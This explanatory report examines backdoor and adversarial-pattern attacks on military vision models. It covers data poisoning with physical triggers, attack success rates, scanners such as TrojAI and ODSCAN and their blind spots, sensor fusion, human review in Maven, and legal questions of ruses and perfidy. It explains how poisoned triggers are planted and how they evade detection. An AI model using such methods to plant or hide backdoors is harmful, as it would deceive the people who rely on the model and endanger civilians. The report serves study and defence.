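Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 pictures of military trucks and civilian cars. An adversary slips in 100 pictures of military trucks with a red triangle on the door, all labelled "civilian car". Only the triangle distinguishes these trucks from the thousands of correctly labelled ones, so the model learns to classify trucks with a red triangle as civilian cars while still recognising other trucks correctly.

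Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the training goal as a sum of two parts. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the θ that minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, t)

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, and ℓ, the loss, grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. The left-hand sum covers clean images xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The right-hand sum, which the developer doesn't know is there, covers altered images x′ⱼ, all with the attacker's chosen label t.

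Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of images containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A backdoor that greatly lowers clean accuracy is of little use to the attacker, because the buyer would probably reject the model.

In the invented example, the two tests might come out like this:

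| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary images: correct answers | 950 (95.0%) | 948 (94.8%) |
| 100 military trucks with a red triangle: called "civilian car" | 3 (3%) | 96 (96%) |

A buyer who runs only the ordinary test sees a difference of two images, which could easily arise between two training runs without tampering. Only someone who knows about the triangle can run the other test. A random sample probably wouldn't reveal the trigger either. If one ordinary image in 10,000 contains a red triangle, a test of 1,000 images has about a 10% chance of including one, and a single extra error would be hard to notice among the 50 that the model makes anyway.

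Besides changing an object's class, a backdoor in a detector can delete a detection box, add a false one or move a real one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers for each of these effects. In its example of a deleted box, the detector misses a zebra carrying a small patch but finds all the others in the picture. The military equivalent would be an enemy detector that misses one truck but detects the rest of the convoy. Some of the triggers work only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, which makes a tester even less likely to find them by chance.

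### Sunglasses, tattoos and earrings

The earliest research used digital marks as triggers. According to Reese and colleagues, the 2017 study BadNets was the first to put backdoors into image classifiers. In a physical example from the study, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign set off a backdoor trained with a yellow square.

Also in 2017, Chen and colleagues reported planting backdoors in face recognition models with about 50 altered images among some 600,000. They said the attacks also worked physically, using eyeglasses and sunglasses, but Wenger and colleagues describe the physical results as mixed and the set of images as small.

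Their own study was much more thorough. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and the rest with one of seven ordinary objects as the trigger. They then trained three existing face models to identify the volunteers. A quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger and were labeled with the wrong name. The table gives each model's attack success rate and the lowest clean accuracy among the three.

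| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

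Without a backdoor, the models labeled about 10% of the photographs as the target, as expected when one person in ten is the target. In backdoored models, most of the objects raised this share to well over 90%.

Earrings were the trigger that clearly failed, because they hang at the edge of the face, an area that face models make little use of. DenseNet learned the earring trigger fairly well, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%, too low for any buyer to accept.

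The paper understates the effect on clean accuracy by calling it negligible. Models without a backdoor were right 99% to 100% of the time, but when the trigger was the stickers or either tattoo, two of the three models dropped to between 90% and 93%, which a buyer expecting 99% might question. Sunglasses were the only trigger that did very well on both measures in all three models.

Corrupting a quarter of the training data would require extensive access, so the researchers also tested a weaker attacker, who supplied the photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the training data. A quarter of those photographs contained the trigger. Sunglasses, the bandana and the tattoos still succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, but the stickers fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. Training on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana edited in also created backdoors that the real objects activated.

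Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test images did little to stop the larger objects from triggering the backdoor. This suggests that a poor camera might disrupt a backdoor less than it disrupts a finely detailed adversarial pattern, although the researchers simulated the poor image quality and did not film anyone from far away.

### Matching people the model has never seen

Wenger and colleagues' models classified each face as one of ten people, all of whom were in the training data. A real face matcher mostly compares people who were not in its training data. It outputs only a list of numbers for each face, so an attacker cannot simply train it to return a particular name.

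Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that backdoors designed for models that recognize a fixed list of people perform poorly in real matching. The backdoored models also made so many errors on ordinary faces that few buyers would want them. Voth and colleagues then devised a training method that plants a working backdoor in a matcher, but an attacker would have to control both the developer's training process and the training data.

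Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that altering the training data can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. Several of them work for Thales, a French defence and security company. Their backdoor makes the matcher produce similar numbers for any face that carries the trigger. When the matcher was tested alone, the backdoor succeeded in up to 100% of cases, even when altered images made up a small fraction of 1% of the training data.

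This backdoor works only if an accomplice has enrolled while wearing the trigger. In an invented example with three numbers per face, suppose the trigger pushes every face towards (0, 0, 1). An insider wears it while enrolling at a guarded gate, and the system stores (0, 0.28, 0.96). An intruder later wears the same trigger, and the system computes (0.28, 0, 0.96). The similarity is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.70 the gate opens. The intruder scores only 0.22 against a cleared employee who enrolled normally at (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is below the threshold.

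An attack that worked against normally enrolled people would be far more dangerous. Le Roux and colleagues call this a "master face" backdoor, but they could not make it work well. Its average success rate was at most 15.2% with faint patterns covering the entire face, which are hard to produce in real life, and at most 9.4% with patches.

The other parts of a recognition system can also block an attack. A face has to pass a face detector and a check for masks and photographs before it reaches the matcher. For one patch trigger, averaged over 20 combinations of models, the detector found 99.2% of the faces, the check accepted 20.3% of those, and the backdoored matcher matched 97.6% of the faces that reached it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 20%, so a test of the matcher alone would have overstated the attack's success rate nearly fivefold.

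Backdoors in the other two components could also lead to false matches. A glasses trigger planted in the software that checks for masks got through the whole system 36.5% of the time, more often than the patches aimed at the matcher. A buyer who examines only the matcher could therefore miss a backdoor in another component.

Le Roux and colleagues also tested a computed mask on a matcher without a backdoor. When an insider had enrolled wearing the same mask, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time, slightly more often than the patch backdoors planted in the matcher. For this kind of intrusion, corrupting the matcher's training data gave the attacker almost no advantage.

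In a physical test, the researchers used a beige sticky note as the trigger and photographed ten people nine times over two days. The trigger produced a false match in up to 70% of cases, but in only about 20% when the two photographs were taken on different days, probably because the light had changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a military gate, where the insider would usually have enrolled long before the intruder arrived. Enrolment staff would also probably question the sticky note.

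Avoiding a watchlist might be easier, because it would not require an insider. In the example, a wanted person whose entry is stored at (0.8, 0.6, 0) would score only 0.22 against it while wearing the trigger, and the system would report no match. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the backdoor works. A scarf or a turned head can also prevent a match, without access to the training data.

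### Triggers for object detectors

*Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) provides the clearest physical demonstration on detectors. In its tests, four kinds of detector, including YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, failed to detect people wearing an ordinary T-shirt from a market. The researchers filmed 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, and report that the effect persisted despite changes in movement, distance, angle and lighting.

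Other physical triggers have been less robust. *Detector Collapse* (2024) studied detectors for self-driving cars and varied the camera's distance from one to five metres. A trigger with a fixed pattern became much less effective as the distance and angle changed. Training the model to respond to the general features of a basketball, and then using a real ball as the trigger, worked better.

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) varies the trigger's size during training to account for distance, and reports success in digital, simulated and physical tests. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger, which the researchers photographed from several angles and inserted at many sizes and positions. According to the literature review in *CIS-BA* (2025), most earlier methods tie one trigger to one object and try to cover every real-world condition in training.

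These demonstrations used T-shirts, balls and mugs, mostly at short range. A mug is roughly 10 cm wide, so it would be smaller than one pixel in an aerial survey image where each pixel covers 15 cm. A trigger for a surveillance aircraft would have to be much larger, or be a feature of the whole vehicle. A small attack drone's camera captures more detail as it approaches, but a small trigger would start to work only late in the flight, after the detector might already have found the truck.

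*AutoDetect* calls for recordings of military vehicles with physical patches, which suggests that no suitable public dataset existed in 2025. The results with people and everyday objects make a trigger on a military vehicle plausible, but they can't show at what distance it would work.

### Triggers that go off by accident

An ordinary object makes a good trigger because it attracts no attention, but other people may own one too. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2024) identifies accidental activation as "a significant limitation" of physical backdoors planted without changing any labels. In its experiments, objects not chosen as triggers also caused the model to give the attacker's answer.

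An army would face an awkward choice between a common trigger and a rare one. If a common tarpaulin hid trucks from the enemy's detector, the enemy would probably notice eventually that the detector was missing vehicles with tarpaulins. A rare mark would seldom activate the backdoor by accident, but the enemy could recognise it more easily after capturing two or three vehicles that carried it.

One of Le Roux and colleagues' backdoored matchers behaved normally when tested alone, but matched every face with every other once they installed it in a full system. They suspect that the grey padding the system added while straightening faces had become a trigger. A test of the complete system would have exposed this backdoor immediately.

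Models can also develop something like a trigger without an attacker planting one. If most of the cows in the training images stand on grass, a model may learn to associate grass with cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that an adversary who finds one could use it much like a planted trigger.

### Where an adversary could get access

Developers often collect training images from the internet, and some large datasets consist of images hosted on many websites. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker could buy the expired domain of one such site and replace the images stored there. Anyone who later downloaded the dataset would receive the altered images from a source they trusted. Military developers also use online material, including the datasets assembled from Telegram and YouTube.

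However, an attacker who alters a public dataset may not control the model a particular army trains. The attacker has to guess who will use the data, for what purpose and with which classes. Developers may also discard the altered images, resize them or correct their labels.

Contractors and insiders who label images or run the training already have access. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model by changing its code. Most of their other examples concern the theft of code and trade secrets. These cases show that insiders can reach valuable models, but stealing a model is different from planting a trigger that still works after the buyer's tests.

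Developers usually build a detector by taking a model that someone else trained on general images and adapting it with their own. BadNets showed that a backdoor can survive this adaptation, and the attack in *Dangerous Cloaking* worked whether the victim bought a finished detector or adapted a corrupted one. An army that adapts a public model using only its own secret images could therefore still inherit a backdoor from that model.

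**Hosting and updates.** Someone who can change a model's internal numbers directly can plant a trigger without access to the training data. Reese and colleagues describe research by the security company Wiz that found weaknesses in the AI services of SAP and Hugging Face. These could have given intruders access to other customers' models. Each update to a military model creates a similar opening, because the owner has to trust a new file and repeat any checks made on the old one. An intruder with that much access could also cause simpler kinds of damage, so sceptics worry more about conventional hacking.

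### Scanning a finished model

Early defences did badly against physical triggers. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences on their backdoored face models, excluding the models triggered by earrings. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change that would make a model give the same answer to every image, flagged 60% of the models triggered by stickers, 30% of those triggered by tape, 10% of those triggered by sunglasses, and none of those triggered by the bandana or either tattoo.

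Two other defences search the training data for altered photographs. One found 41% to 45% of them, but removing these barely reduced the attack's success. The other had a false alarm rate of at least 58%. The fourth defence checks images while the system is running, and caught 11% to 41% of those with a trigger. According to Wenger and colleagues, all four defences depend on a trigger producing unusual activity inside the model, but the model processes a bandana much like other things people wear.

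The largest effort to do better was TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2019. TrojAI calls backdoors "trojans". NIST and its partners prepared 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify the ones with backdoors. The teams submitted their software without seeing the test models, so they couldn't tune it to them.

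Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast, but works less well on large models and usually needs similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would make the model err in a consistent way. It is slower but was arguably more successful.

ODSCAN, a program from a team led by Purdue University, applies trigger inversion to detectors. It picks two classes, such as truck and car, and places a patch on or near the trucks in a few clean images. It then adjusts the patch's shape and colours to make the detector report cars, dropping unpromising boxes to save time. It flags the model if it finds a patch that works reliably and with high confidence. ODSCAN took a few minutes per detector, while older scanners would have needed about 50 hours.

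Scanning for a hidden trigger is difficult because a patch can also fool a clean detector. In some clean models, ODSCAN found patches that worked more than half the time because of the same weakness that adversarial patterns exploit. The program has to distinguish these from patches that work so well that someone must have trained the detector to respond to them.

TrojAI's main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. The best score on object detectors was 0.96 in 2022 and 0.93 in a harder 2023 round with more varied models and data. ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 object detectors from both rounds, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task.

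These figures are impressive, but half the test models had backdoors. If an army checks 1,000 models and only one has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 94% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 6% of clean ones will probably catch that one and also flag about 60 clean models. A flagged model would then have less than a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. The scan would still help the army choose which models to examine more closely, but it could not justify accusing a supplier.

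The test models were also unlike military ones. NIST's 2022 *Round 10 Holdout Dataset* contains 144 detectors trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. NIST inserted the triggers digitally, mostly as coloured or textured polygons, and ODSCAN searches for polygons. ODSCAN's results may therefore not apply to triggers such as a T-shirt or unusual headlights on a truck. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) have since proposed a method for identifying natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses.

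Reese and colleagues also report that many scanners were highly sensitive to how NIST had trained the models, and that a method that worked on images often failed on text. A less reliable backdoor can also be harder to find. In one test on language models, four scanners that had scored perfectly did worse on models whose triggers worked less often, and the weakest did roughly as well as guessing. In another test, the median drop in score was less than 0.05. Nobody reported the same comparison for detectors, though an attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that hides a truck half the time.

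A developer who controls training has better defences against a backdoor than a buyer who has only the finished model. Le Roux and colleagues found that their matchers learned the backdoored identity faster than any genuine person. When they removed the ten identities that a model learned fastest, the backdoor disappeared. They tested this only on their own attacks, and an adversary who knew about the defence might find a way to slow that learning.

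### Removing a backdoor, and whether anyone has found one in use

An owner who finds a backdoor may want to remove it rather than discard a model that may have been expensive to train. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, simple pruning, which deletes some of a model's internal connections, left the trigger working in 24% of cases. It also cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so pruning as a precaution could ruin a model that had no backdoor. The best method listed corrected the model's internal activity using 300 reference images. It left the trigger working in 7% of cases and kept accuracy at 96% or above.

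Performance fell when the reference images came from a different setting, and the trigger then worked 29% of the time. That would matter to an army moving a model from one theatre to another. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trigger is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

No backdoor in a fielded military detector or face matcher appears to be publicly documented. Reese and colleagues write more generally that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". They report that scans of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, but warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety.

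The scans provide some evidence because the researchers looked for backdoors instead of waiting for reports of failures. But military models are not in public repositories, and an army that found a backdoor in one would have good reason not to disclose it. An army might also never notice a backdoor. If a trigger made a detector miss a truck, the operators would see what looked like an ordinary missed detection and could easily blame distance, dust or poor light.

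## Does a wrong machine output lead to a wrong military decision?

A detector's error affects a battle only if several later steps fail to correct it. A drone usually films the same place many times, and software joins the detections into a track. Other sensors may add evidence, and a person may review the result before anyone decides to strike. These steps are fairly good at removing false alarms but worse at recovering a vehicle that the detector missed, because each step works mostly from the previous one's output.

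### Repeated looks at the same truck

Suppose a detector finds a military truck in 90% of looks, and an adversarial pattern cuts this to 30%. If a drone takes ten looks and they are independent, so that a miss on one does not make a miss on the next more likely, the chance of missing the truck all ten times is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The detector therefore still has about a 97% chance of finding the truck at least once.

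One detection may not be enough, because detectors also raise false alarms. If a hay bale has a 5% chance of passing for a truck in each look, ten independent looks will produce at least one false detection about 40% of the time. Requiring three detections reduces that to about 1%. The chance of exactly k detections in n independent looks is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the chance of detection in each look and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k looks out of n. For the attacked truck, the chances of zero, one and two detections are about 0.03, 0.12 and 0.23. They add up to 0.38, which leaves a 0.62 chance of at least three.

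If the looks fail together, the pattern works in all ten or in none, so the chance of detection stays at 0.3 however many looks the drone takes. In the table's intermediate case, the drone films the truck five times from each of two directions. Looks from the same direction fail together, but the two directions are independent.

| Situation | At least one detection | At least three detections |
|---|---|---|
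| No pattern, independent looks | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Pattern, independent looks | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Pattern, two independent directions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pattern, all looks fail together | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a fixed pattern, real footage moves towards the bottom of this table because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and whatever fooled the detector in one is still there in the next. Drifting smoke or a shaking camera may spoil some frames but not others. Failures also become less alike as the drone circles, descends or waits for the light to change.

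RAND's figure of one detection every 3.3 seconds assumes that each look is independent, so it is close to the best case for the defender. If a trial reports only the average detection rate, readers can't tell which row of the table applies. Testers would also have to publish how long the detector went without finding the vehicle.

### Tracking, and a crash in Arizona

A tracker can keep following a vehicle that goes undetected in a few frames, provided it keeps a record of where the vehicle was. Zhang and colleagues use a road accident to show what happens when that record is lost. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and nobody had attacked any of these sensors.

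In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software reclassified the woman at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and American accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

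An adversarial pattern could exploit the same flaw without hiding a truck from the detector. If the detector labels the truck a building in one frame and a car in the next, a tracker built like Uber's may never form a track. A tracker that follows position regardless of class would be much harder to disrupt this way.

### Adding other sensors

Suppose the attacked camera detects a truck in 30% of looks, and a thermal camera, which the printed pattern does not affect, detects it in 80%. If the system reports a truck whenever either camera detects one, and the two fail independently, its chance of detecting the truck in one look is 1 − (0.7 × 0.2), or 0.86. If the system requires both cameras to agree, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, which is worse than the attacked camera alone. However, accepting a detection from either camera increases false alarms. If each camera mistakes a hay bale for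 a truck 5% of the time, the pair will do so almost 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues point out that majority voting among three sensors would have failed in Tempe, where two of the three did not correctly detect the woman. An object that is unusual for one sensor can also be unusual for another. They recommend that the system keep a running record of every object in the scene and match new detections to it, regardless of the class each sensor reports.

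A 2022 study stated that each adversarial attack worked on only one type of sensor and that a system with several types would probably defeat such attacks. It based this on reasoning and an interview with a DARPA expert, and did not test a combined system. The Dutch experiments with digital overlays give this some support, because an overlay computed for visible light had little effect on a thermal detector, but those overlays were not designed to fool both. An adversary who expected a thermal camera would try to evade it too, and ordinary concealment, such as parking a truck in a barn, already hides a vehicle from both cameras.

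Sensors can also share a weakness that their owner does not suspect. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. Repeated stripes or checks cause errors because the software can match a stripe in one view with the wrong stripe in the other. The researchers found the same fault in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When they projected a simple checked pattern onto the back of a car, an autonomous vehicle's software estimated that part of the car was close enough to trigger braking, when it was actually farther away. Using two cameras and two kinds of software gave no protection because both relied on the same kind of comparison. The experiment tested distance estimates, not identification, so it supports a warning about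 shared faults more than a claim that stripes would hide a truck.

### Detecting patterns and training against them

A defender can also search for signs of tampering. Zhang and colleagues tried this on speech recordings by plotting the clips according to their main statistical differences. Clips with added static, lower volume or reduced quality were clearly separate from normal speech, but clips with a computed attack were much harder to distinguish. They did not repeat the test on images, where a printed pattern may be easier to notice than faint noise in a recording.

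A strange pattern fails to hide a vehicle if it triggers an alarm that makes someone look at the spot, even if the alarm doesn't identify the vehicle. But shop signs, tarpaulins and graffiti are strange too, and could cause false alarms. A general alarm for unfamiliar images would also be unreliable. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, reports that models cannot robustly recognise when an image is out of distribution.

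Training on attacked images is the defense with the best measured result. RAND's radar detector recovered almost all of its lost performance after retraining on images with reflectors, though only against the reflectors used in that training. The National Academies accordingly recommend that "red teams", staff who play the enemy, look for weaknesses so that developers can train against them. They also recommend monitors that detect drops in performance during use. Such a monitor needs something to check the detector's output against, because a missed vehicle produces the same output as an empty field.

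Other defences can cost more than they gain. Zhang and colleagues tested two on their small classifier of everyday objects:

- They split the training data into three parts and trained a separate model on each, so that an army could switch models if an enemy stole one. Under a black-box attack these models were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.
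- They scrambled the pixels of each image in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

They also propose running several detectors on the same footage at different magnifications. Patterns are fragile when their scale changes, so one pattern is unlikely to work at every magnification, but the paper does not measure the benefit. Several detectors also need more computing power than one, and a small attack drone may not have it.

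The Florida researchers instead changed the distance calculation so that the software recognises repeated patterns and avoids the false match. They tested the change in simulation and on a real vehicle. The University of Florida announcement gives no figures for the improvement, but this kind of repair does not require prior knowledge of the attacker's particular pattern.

### What a human reviewer can correct

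Human review is a strong check on adversarial patterns, because the patterns are designed to mislead a model, and a person will usually still recognise a van covered in coloured shapes. The reviewer needs a sharp enough image, time to study it, and preferably some evidence besides the machine's label. Human review works poorly on radar images, because only trained analysts can tell vehicles apart in them.

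Reviewers can do little about vehicles the software never flagged. They could sample the unflagged footage, but there is an enormous amount of it. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by Mande and Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. At that rate, checking 1% of a day's images would take the analyst about ten months.

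People also miss things that software finds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the US military's main AI programme, which began in 2017 with software to analyse drone video. During one live raid, a Maven algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A military that turned the software off for fear of adversarial patterns would lose detections like this one.

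Operators using the Maven Smart System, now part of Maven, can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order a strike. According to CSIS, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In an earlier series of exercises, a cell of about 20 people using it performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the goal is 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

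Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She said commanders still make the final decision, but the pace is eroding their ability to check what they are given. CSIS, by contrast, says the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. It supports the claim about speed with figures for staff and targets, but gives no error rates to support the claim about rigour.

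**Undue trust.** One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus takes this as a sign that the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting is shrinking. The officer's account does not show that he or she accepted anything wrong, since someone with long experience of reliable software would also approve its detections quickly. An adversary would want to exploit this habit of quick approval.

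The error rate of human reviewers can greatly affect how often a wrong machine output leads to a wrong decision. Suppose an adversarial pattern on a civilian van makes a detector report it as a military truck in 60% of encounters. If reviewers wrongly accept one in ten of these reports, 6% of encounters lead to an approved strike. If haste or trust in the software makes them accept one in two, 30% do, even though the detector's error rate hasn't changed.

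When jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can review its camera feed. If the drone is tracking a vehicle that its operator chose, a human has at least checked the target once. But if the drone is searching for targets by itself, a false detection can lead to a strike within seconds without any human check.

### How well people and machines identify vehicles

In 2024, Bloomberg reported the best-known public comparison between soldiers and Maven's software. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same two main figures and says that desert settings were overrepresented in the training data. That would explain the lower accuracy in snow, which can occur without an adversary.

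The figures are hard to use for anything more exact because they come without a false-detection rate or a threshold, and it is unclear whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images or how long the soldiers had. If the software found 60% of tanks and a soldier then confirmed 84% of those, only about half of all the tanks would pass both steps. The soldier alone would do better on any given image, but no army has enough soldiers to look at every image.

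The earlier and later figures do not show a trend. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first deployment, in Somalia, but the 60% seems to be the share of tanks that the software identified correctly, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The Ukrainian ministry's 70% for its Avengers system has no human figure to compare it with. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no new accuracy figure. The 2024 numbers therefore probably understate what the software can do now, but public sources don't show by how much.

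### Hiding a target and inventing one

Repeated looks make a truck harder to hide, but they can also help an attacker make a civilian vehicle a target. Suppose a pattern makes a van look like a military truck in 30% of independent looks. Over ten looks, the detector has a 0.97 probability of making this mistake at least once and a 0.62 probability of making it at least three times, the same probabilities as for the attacked truck.

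A stricter rule requiring seven detections out of ten would protect the van, which the system would report only about 1% of the time. The system would still report an ordinary military truck about 99% of the time, but it would report a military truck under the first attack only 1% of the time. An operator cannot choose a number of detections that guards fully against both attacks.

Human review helps more against a false target than against a hidden one. A defender that misses a truck may lose soldiers or an opportunity, while a false target may lead to civilian deaths and, as with decoys, a wasted weapon.

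In late 2020, the US Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank at a base in North Carolina, according to Army Times. The decoy stood in for a real target, so identifying it was the purpose of the test, but in a war the same detection would have been a mistake.

An adversary could also exploit the rule that determines whether a weapon strikes. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines a weapon that holds fire when it counts too many civilians near its target. A pattern that makes the weapon count dozens of civilians who are not there would protect the target, even if the weapon had identified the target correctly.

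### Ruses, precautions and who counts as the attacker

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys. As quoted in Price (2020), it defines ruses as acts "intended to mislead an adversary or to induce him to act recklessly" that break no other rule. Kwik, a researcher in international law, classes most measures against AI as ruses and notes that an expert manual on air warfare lists false optical signals among lawful ruses. On this view, painting a truck so that a detector misses it would normally be lawful.

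The side that uses the detector keeps its legal duties even when the enemy deceives it unlawfully. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Kwik adds that they must allow for what the enemy can be expected to do. He also argues that an army that released a badly poisoned system could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. A commander who knows that patterns can fool a detector would therefore find it hard to defend a review too fast to catch such patterns.

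Responsibility is less clear when deception causes weapons to fire on civilians. In Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik describes a hypothetical case in which one side hands out toy turtles at a market. A pattern on the shells causes the other side's automatic guns to misidentify the turtles as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of villagers. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the enemy's guns, because the people who handed them out wanted the villagers to be killed.

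The case is harder when one side only wants the enemy to waste ammunition and does not care what gets hit. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by legal experts, covers a similar problem in hacking. Under the manual, hackers who choose the target or intend indiscriminate strikes take on an attacker's responsibilities. If they only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, those responsibilities seem to stay with the weapon's owner, although the hackers may still have broken a general duty to spare civilians. Kwik finds it odd to rely so much on states of mind, as criminal law does, but accepts that foreseeable harm should help decide who the attacker is.

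The distinction matters because someone who carries out an attack must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, while someone who uses a mere countermeasure does not. The person using a countermeasure must still take constant care to spare civilians, and could not lawfully set off a weapon in a street they knew to be crowded.

### Can anyone commit perfidy against a machine?

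Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects them or someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol and dispute how much harm the ban covers, but the Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid killing or wounding "treacherously".

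The wording of the perfidy rule is hard to apply to a detector, because a detector does not believe anything. On a strict reading, fooling one could be perfidy only if a person was also deceived. White, Kwik and Velenczei reject that reading in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026). In their example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles imitates the electronic signals of a medical convoy. The enemy's software holds fire, and the convoy then releases drones that kill the defenders. They argue that the software relied on the signal in every way that matters, because it held back an otherwise lawful attack.

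Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox. The more carefully an army programs its weapons to respect protected people and vehicles, the more an enemy gains by imitating them. If the law allowed such imitation, armies would have reason to make their software ignore the signs of protection. This is a strong argument about the rule's purpose, but the text still contains the word "believe". Kwik had left the question open in 2024. Kwik also wrote or co-wrote all three of these works on deceiving AI, so they develop one line of thought and are not evidence of a consensus among lawyers.

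Whether painting a truck to fool a detector is perfidy would depend largely on what the detector reports and what the army does next. If the detector misses the truck, the paint works like camouflage, because nobody has claimed protection. If the detector reports a civilian car and soldiers use that to get close and kill, it could be perfidy under the broader reading. If the army uses the paint only to escape, it has not killed, injured or captured anyone, so Article 37 would not apply.

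Intent would be difficult to prove. Kwik notes that the people who design a pattern often can't see the enemy system's output. They may know that their trucks survive without knowing whether the detector labels them as cars or ambulances, or misses them. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that investigators would need access to the deceiving side's systems and design records, which an army at war is unlikely to hand over.

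## What has been seen in use: tyres on bombers, striped trucks and patterned cars

Russian forces have laid car tyres on parked bombers and painted supply trucks in black-and-white patterns, and many observers explain both as attempts to confuse software. Photographs from Russia and Ukraine show the tyres and paint, but not their purpose or whether they worked. In August 2026 an American researcher drove a car covered in a computed pattern past a roadside surveillance camera. Nobody appears to have published detection rates with and without the tyres, paint or pattern for any of the three cases.

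### Tyres on Russian aircraft

Low-resolution satellite images first showed Tu-95MS bombers with odd coverings at Engels-2, a Russian air base. A sharper image from the satellite company Maxar, taken on 28 August 2023, shows tyres on the wings and on top of the fuselage. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matches a photograph from the Telegram channel Fighterbomber to a satellite image taken on 6 September. Both show a Su-34 strike aircraft in the same parking place near Voronezh, about 160 km from the Ukrainian border. There is little doubt that the tyres were real and that Russia used them at more than one base.

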